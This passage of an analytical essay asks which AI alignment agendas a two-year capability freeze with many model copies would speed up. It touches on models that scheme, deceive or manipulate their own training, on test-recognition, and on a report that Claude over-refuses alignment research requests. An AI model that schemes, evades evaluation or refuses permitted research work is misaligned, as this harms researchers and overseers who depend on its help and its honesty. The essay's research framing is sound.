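In practice, nobody knows r. Shared weights and training data are one source of correlation. Agents that have gone through entropy collapse are also likely to share assumptions, and even varied agents may follow the same methods or face reviewers with the same biases. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others may go unnoticed. New ones can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable at the same time.

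Correlation between copies of a model does more harm when they judge safety than when they search for a good idea. If the copies all propose similar methods, the laboratory wastes some labor but can see that the score isn't rising. Their agreement on a mistaken safety judgment, however, looks like strong evidence that the judgment is right.

A lab could ask an agent to choose a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues note that the lab then has to trust the agent's choice.

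### Can checking keep up?

For some work, a computer can do most of the checking. In the August study, software scored the methods, so nobody had to read every paper the agents wrote. Automatic scores also aren't affected by fatigue or by how well the work is written. But the scores have to measure the right thing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of that study, limits its claims to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and acknowledges that these only approximate misbehavior in real use. It also leaves open whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

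People still design most of these measures. If agents start to design them too, a flaw in one measure will affect every project that tries to improve its score on that measure, so it makes sense for people to spend more of their limited reviewing time on the measures than on individual results.

Using several companies' models is another way to reduce shared errors, though different models can still make the same mistakes. This option is available under frozen capability because it needs only existing models, and Petri's judges already work this way. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used exam-style questions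 and a résumé-screening task, so the figure could be quite different for research.

Using different models also doesn't reduce the risk from relying on a single theory. In the example with ten papers, the risk would stay at 2.5 percent even if models from ten companies wrote them, as long as all ten papers relied on the persona selection model. A laboratory would do better to require some studies to start from different assumptions.

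Carlsmith proposes using research that people can check to get better at checking the rest. If agents could do empirical alignment research as well as the best human researchers, a lab could have them run huge numbers of experiments on methods for evaluating conceptual work.

Many of these experiments start with a question whose answer the experimenters already know. For example, one AI can argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, to see whether a person who doesn't know the subject picks correctly. Experimenters could also test whether physicists from other fields can use a model to reproduce recent string theory results that the model has never seen. Or they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch them.

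Another kind of experiment tests whether good work on easy problems predicts good work on hard ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it can also handle the third.

Agents could do much of this in parallel, since each combination of a subject, a method and a group of judges is a separate experiment. People would still be a bottleneck where the judges have to be human. AI systems could replace some of the human judges, but someone would have to check that the same things fool both.

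Bowkis and colleagues support this kind of research and suggest similar tests, but doubt that current methods are good enough. Evidence from the first two levels doesn't prove anything about the third, because nobody can grade the third directly. Splitting a large judgment into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and experts may still disagree on some of them, such as how much one can learn about a real misaligned model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Existing methods such as debate also have no satisfactory way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

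To reduce the last problem, they suggest that an agent regularly replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture its lessons. The new studies would be scored by how well another agent, seeing only them, could predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would then have much less to read and fewer connections to keep track of. But if every original paper shared a false assumption, the new studies could inherit it and still get a perfect score.

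They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This could show which errors get past reviewers and which review methods work best. Today's models are capable enough for this, and the results are easy to score because the first team knows where it put the errors.

Carlsmith's full proposal is more demanding, because it assumes agents as good as the best human researchers. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 were not that good. If a freeze began with similar agents, people would have to design most of the experiments on checking, and the agents would mainly run them.

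## Which agendas would a workforce of fixed capability speed up?

If governments and AI companies agreed to hold AI capabilities at their current level for two years, laboratories could run more copies of existing models, and human researchers would have two more years to work before the next generation arrived.

The heads of some AI companies now want a much milder version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers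 can learn far more from today's models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on alignment, interpretability, more testing, and running laboratories better.

Amodei's plan would let companies go on training better models, so it would not hold capability fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He suggests a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this rule, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 months. Holding capability fixed for two years would be a far bigger intervention.

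### Two years with a hundred times the labor

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of what such a hold could achieve. Suppose extra copies provide 100 times as much labor for the parallel part of each agenda, while the serial part goes no faster. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would fit into the two years. Its last column assumes that the copies duplicate so much of one another's work that 100 times the labor gets only 10 times as much of the parallel part done.

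| Serial fraction | 100 times the parallel labor | Unlimited parallel labor | 100 times the labor, heavy duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34 years | 40 years | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 4 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |

Even without extra copies, every agenda would make two years of progress during the two-year hold. The copies therefore account for about 32 of the 34 years of progress when the serial fraction is 0.05, but only about 0.2 of the 2.2 years when it is 0.9. Extending the hold by three months would help the most serial agenda more than all the added labor would.

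Nobody has measured the serial fraction of any alignment agenda. The three values are round numbers that show how much the result depends on it. Estimating a real one would require recording which steps in a research program waited for which others, and a better tool could change the answer. An agenda may also run out of useful work, and thirty-four years' worth of model testing might consist mostly of unnecessary tests. The calculation leaves out shortages of chips and reviewers too, so it is better at showing which agendas would gain more than at predicting the size of the gain.

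### Evaluations and the study of model behavior

Wen and colleagues write that the key bottleneck in alignment research is "moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". They use "designing evals" to mean finding measures on which agents can improve without exploiting quirks of the test.

Copies would greatly speed up the rest of this agenda, because the work of running a finished test is easy to divide among them, as Anthropic's pilot of Petri showed. Copies could also change one detail of a scenario at a time to find out what causes a behavior.

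*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes failures that have no benchmark, and so no score for agents to improve, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring. One remedy it proposes is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the model would find hard to recognize as one. Agents could work on this tool in parallel during a hold, because they could easily score each version by how reliably its tests brought out the behavior. The tool would let agents do some of the work of designing evaluations in parallel, but someone would still have to notice the failure first.

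Another proposal is to train a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which new failures will appear in the next one. A hold would make this difficult to test. Researchers could hide the latest generation's failures from the forecasting model and see whether it predicted them, but the model would have only a handful of generations to learn from, and no new one would arrive.

Even when a test seems well specified, an agent looking for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to try to provoke, how to build the environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to put in its report. A thousand copies of the same model will tend to make the same choices. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small decisions affect much bigger judgments later, such as whether an experiment is valid.

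This agenda would probably produce the largest increase in results. How much those results improved safety would depend on how many good new tests people could think of.

### Alignment post-training

Post-training is the training that shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The alignment part teaches the model things like honesty and resistance to jailbreaks. Yueh-Han and colleagues write that progress here "is still bottlenecked by human researcher time". Someone has to propose a method, run it, and check that the improvement carries over to new situations without damaging the model's general abilities.

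Their agents did all of this for ten known failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers who contributed ideas were paid $150 an hour. Of all the agendas, post-training therefore has the most direct evidence that copies of a fixed model can speed it up.

The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 is especially relevant to a hold because a slightly weaker model did the work. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, while two published post-training pipelines used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers and more than 1.4 million human comparisons. This comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because the agent was fixing ten specific failures in a model that had already had some alignment training. Still, a person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, at one minute each.

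The August runs leveled off within days, so assigning a hundred times as many agents to the same benchmarks would probably add little. To use the extra agents well, a laboratory would need a steady supply of new benchmarks, so it would still face the problem of designing evaluations.

Some failures would also take much longer to work on. The agents in August trained a model for half an hour and then scored it, but harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Yueh-Han and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If each round of training and testing took a week, a two-year hold would still allow about 100 rounds in sequence, which is a lot, and agents could try many methods in each round.

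Fixes can also interfere with one another. For example, consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change, and it can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. Agents could test many combinations of fixes at once, but they would need another round whenever a combination caused a new problem.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the methods would still work after the hold. Wen and colleagues found that some kinds of method mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones, and they expect the reverse can happen too. During a hold, researchers would have plenty of time to check whether the improvements in the August study survive further training, but they couldn't test them on the next generation of models.

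### Interpretability

Interpretability research should suit agents well. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls it "a dream problem for research agents", because all the experiments run on a computer and researchers can test an explanation by changing the model's internals. Tan found that ordinary coding agents could already do interpretability research when asked. He said the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that ran them.

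Agents can share the work of looking for circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task inside a model. For example, researchers found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that identify indirect objects. These heads help the model finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that methods for finding the relevant parts of a model are increasingly automatic, but explaining what those parts do still largely requires human analysis.

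Agents can also write explanations, but it is hard to check whether the explanations are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that there is often no known correct answer to compare them with, and that two valid explanations may describe a circuit at different levels of detail. An automated system seemed to do about as well as human experts when its explanations were compared with theirs, but the agreement hid other problems. One risk is that a model that has memorized the published explanation could give the right answer without understanding the circuit, and a thousand copies of it would all give the same answer.

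Agents can take over some of the reviewing. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an interpretability paper together with its code and data, reruns the experiments and checks whether the findings generalize. The agent agreed with human judges more than 80 percent of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This is promising because separate papers can be reviewed in parallel. But checking that an experiment supports a paper's claim is easier than deciding whether the claim matters for safety.

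Unless interpretability tools improve, a laboratory that assigned ten thousand agents to interpretability might mostly get more behavioral testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, reports that current tools for looking inside models haven't clearly helped agents. One such tool is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The review also notes that agents can study a model purely through its behavior.

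Researchers disagree about how far interpretability can go. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team now favors problems where it can measure its progress, and these are easier to give to agents. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* is more optimistic and proposes training an AI assistant to answer people's questions about a model, using information that passes through a channel people can inspect. More computing power and data would make the assistant better. If this works, the agenda might benefit more from computing power than from agents, and the hold would have to allow the training.

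### Scalable oversight

Debate between AI models rests on the hope that a person can settle a complicated question by checking one disputed step. That can work for a mathematical proof, because a single false step invalidates it. It is much harder to judge this way how likely a model is to be scheming, because that requires weighing many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original debate proposal, see the bottleneck here. They write that "subtasks will still require judgement" and consider it an open question how often people can judge the parts of an alignment question better than the whole.

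Debate has practical difficulties too. Africa describes it as a hard reinforcement learning problem in which each turn depends on the earlier ones and the reward is sparse and flawed. The Google DeepMind team also needed benchmarks and datasets before it had anything to optimize. Agents could build benchmarks and datasets quickly, and they could run thousands of debates in parallel, even though the turns within each debate must happen in sequence.

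Copies would be most useful for testing oversight methods on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. A hold would make this easier, because the models' training data would stay the same while researchers kept publishing. After two years, researchers would have two years of finished work that none of the models had seen. Agents could try to reproduce the conclusions, or take over a project halfway through from its notes and code, and researchers could compare different ways of supervising them.

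The April weak-to-strong study is the best evidence that agents can advance this agenda, although the one method researchers tried on a production model made no clear difference. A hold would give laboratories time to try many more methods on large models. Extra copies of the agents would do much less to speed up experiments that need human judges.

People would still have to decide how far to trust a method on questions that nobody can answer, and that decision would probably delay the agenda more than a shortage of experiments would.

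### Theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is known for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera. The model has information about the theft that the people watching the screen lack. ARC asks how to train the model to report that information when the people grading its answers can't tell that the diamond is gone. Agent foundations, a more abstract agenda, studies idealized agents to understand what it means for a system to have goals or to improve itself without changing them.

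Africa thinks formalization is "where most of our agendas are actually bottlenecked". He passes on another researcher's argument that theory could be slower to automate than experimental work, because brute force can partly replace intuition in experiments, but it is hard to check whether a mathematical abstraction has left out something important.

Agents running on a model as good at mathematics as OpenAI's could try to prove or disprove every precise conjecture in alignment theory in parallel. ARC has turned some of its questions into formal conjectures, so it would gain more from these agents than a research program that is still looking for the right definitions.

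Faster proofs could also speed up the search for definitions. Suppose a theorist takes a week to propose a definition and then eleven weeks to find out that it has an unacceptable consequence. In two years, the theorist can finish eight rounds. If an agent can find the problem in a day, the theorist can finish about 90. This speedup comes from having a good enough model. Extra copies add little, because each new definition depends on what was wrong with the last one.

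How much that would help is very uncertain. Anthropic's two studies covered agents working on measurable problems, and there appears to be no comparable study of agents working on alignment theory.

This table compares the agendas. The expected effects are rough judgments of how much the extra copies would add to what people would achieve in two more years.

| Agenda | What copies would speed up | What would stay slow | Expected effect of copies | Confidence |
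|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and model behavior | Running tests, varying scenarios, reproducing odd results | Noticing new failures; deciding what a test should measure | Large | Moderate |
| Alignment post-training | Proposing and testing fixes for failures that have benchmarks | Failures without benchmarks; predicting what will work on later models | Large for known failures, small for others | High for known failures, low for others |
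| Interpretability | Finding circuits, labeling features, checking experiments | Explaining circuits; judging what the explanations mean for safety | Moderate | Low |
| Scalable oversight | Running debates, building datasets, testing methods on known answers | Studies with human judges; combining uncertain evidence | Moderate | Low |
| Theory | Proving or refuting precise conjectures, if existing models are good enough | Finding the right definitions and questions | Large for proofs, small for concepts | Moderate for proofs, low for concepts |

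### What more copies cannot do

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed if enough copies try, but only if success isn't too rare. If each independent attempt has a one in a million chance, there is only a 1 percent chance that any of 10,000 attempts will succeed. If the model lacks an idea that the task requires, the chance per attempt may be practically zero, and then no realistic number of copies will help.

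Rare successes are also useless unless someone can recognize them. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 is right, and a laboratory runs 10,000 attempts through a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. On average, it will accept one correct answer and about 500 wrong ones. For an accepted answer to have even a 50 percent chance of being right, the checker could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers. Software that verifies formal proofs can be that strict, though someone still has to make sure it is verifying the right statement. Nobody has a checker nearly that strict for a new definition of deception or a plan for aligning future systems.

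Checking intermediate steps makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a project has ten steps in sequence, and an agent gets each step right half the time. If 100 agents each attempt the whole project and nobody checks their work until the end, the chance that any of them gets every step right is only 9 percent. If someone can reliably check each step, ten agents can attempt the first step, all continue from a correct result, and do the same for each later step. They then have a 99 percent chance of finishing the project. The checked attempts make the project much more likely to succeed, but it still takes ten steps in sequence.

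In post-training, researchers can use a benchmark to catch a bad step within an hour, but in agent foundations they may not discover for years that they started from a bad concept. A workforce of fixed capability might therefore achieve a lot in post-training and very little in agent foundations, even if the individual agents were equally good at both.

Copies of one model also share its tendencies. Africa reports that the AI Security Institute found Claude refusing too many requests for help with alignment research. If one copy refuses a task, the others probably will too. A laboratory could train the model to refuse less without making it more capable, so a hold on capability needn't prevent the fix. But someone would have to notice which experiments weren't getting done.

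Copies also cannot show researchers how a more capable model will behave. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive, and that methods that work on these models may fail on systems that surpass people. During a hold, researchers could study existing models thoroughly and practice catching weaker models trained to scheme. But they would still have to extrapolate from the results to the next generation, and ten thousand agents might all make the same mistake in doing so.

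### Where is the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues, Africa and Soares would use the two years quite differently.

Wen and colleagues think that automating research on measurable problems is already practical. People would therefore spend the hold building good measures, while agents would do most of the work to improve the scores. Wen and colleagues are also optimistic about harder problems that have no score, and think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers use today's models to make progress on them. They also hope that handing well-specified work to agents will free people for vaguer and riskier ideas. If researchers now spend half their time on well-specified problems, handing over all of that work would double the time they have for the rest.

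Africa agrees that agents are taking over the execution of research, but expects people to remain essential for turning vague concerns into precise questions. He would stop paying for more capacity to run experiments and instead invest in senior researchers with good taste and in tools that let them direct many agents. During a hold, those researchers would be the scarcest resource, and adding more agents than they could direct would accomplish little.

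These positions are closer than they seem, because designing an evaluation often requires formalization, such as deciding what counts as deceptive alignment. They differ mostly on how much of that formalization experiments can replace, and Africa expects AI to help with formalization only modestly. Early in a hold, a laboratory could test that expectation by asking agents to design evaluations for failures that its researchers already understood but had never published, then checking whether the evaluations caught them.

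If Soares is right that the most important work is a long chain of insights, however, the main benefit of a hold is the extra time. A two-year hold would make up for the two years lost in his toy model, even if nobody ran any extra agents. But two years is only 8 percent of the 25 years he assumes for each long chain, so the hold would let a project finish in time only if it was already nearly done.

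People also disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a big difference. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe that people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks a long enough slowdown would probably require an international agreement, since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei's year or two could produce decades of ordinary progress if most of the remaining work is parallel, but would produce little more than a year or two of it if most of the work is serial.

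A laboratory wouldn't have to choose between these views when assigning its agents, because agents are easy to copy and most of them could do parallel work whichever view was right. Deciding what its best people should do would be harder. Directing and reviewing thousands of agents could easily take up all the time they have to think, which on Soares's view is the most valuable thing a hold provides. If the laboratory took his view seriously, it would leave some of its theorists alone to think for the full two years, even if they had nothing to show for the first one.
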